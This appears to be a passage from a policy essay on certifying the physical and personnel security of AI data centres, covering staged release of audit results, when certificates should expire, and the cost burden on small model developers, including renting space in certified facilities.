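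A certifier could publish its results in two stages. It could immediately release the site's level, the date of the test, the edition of the standard and whether the site had any exceptions, since none of these would reveal how to break in and publishing nothing would protect careless companies as well as careful ones. Details of an unfixed flaw would help thieves, so the certifier could release its main findings later, once the developer had fixed the problems and other sites had checked for them.

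### When a certificate should expire

Mitch and colleagues suggest that authorisation for federal use could last two years, with a new assessment after any major change to the model. A developer that made major updates every four months would need up to six assessments in that time. The scheme would then either keep assessors permanently on site or define "major" so narrowly that few updates counted.

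It would make more sense to base renewal on changes to the site. A new model in the same hall, with the same access rules, hardly changes Ashby's defences. New accelerators, a different network design or a new cooling contractor could change them a great deal, so the certifier should inspect the parts they affect. A new model may still be valuable enough to attract a stronger attacker. The certifier could check whether Ashby's current level is still high enough, without inspecting the whole site again.

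### Small developers

Security rules burden small companies most. Many defence contractors, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, have told officials and researchers that the cost of protecting government information makes it hard to enter the market. Small medical practices have struggled to complete the risk assessments that health-record rules require, even with templates and other help from the government.

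The mandate could have the same effect if the regulator followed Mitch and colleagues' suggestions literally. They would apply the prescribed controls to every tier and suggest SL3 as a possible model for those controls. A ten-person company that trained a small model would then need at least 24 security staff, the SL3 minimum, to protect something few criminals would want to steal. The regulator should either set a much lower baseline for tier 3 developers or exempt them.

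This objection is much weaker for frontier models. Even a company with only 50 employees can afford a security team if it can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. A small developer could also rent part of a certified data centre, as SL3 allows under certain conditions. The owner would provide the walls, guards and shielding, but the developer would still have to vet its own researchers and control their access to the weights.

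The companies that own the largest data centres often build competing models, so a small developer might have to either rent from a rival and trust it with its most valuable file, the model weights, or pay for its own building. The certifier could make renting safer by checking that the owner's staff can't read a tenant's weights, and by giving the tenant the results.
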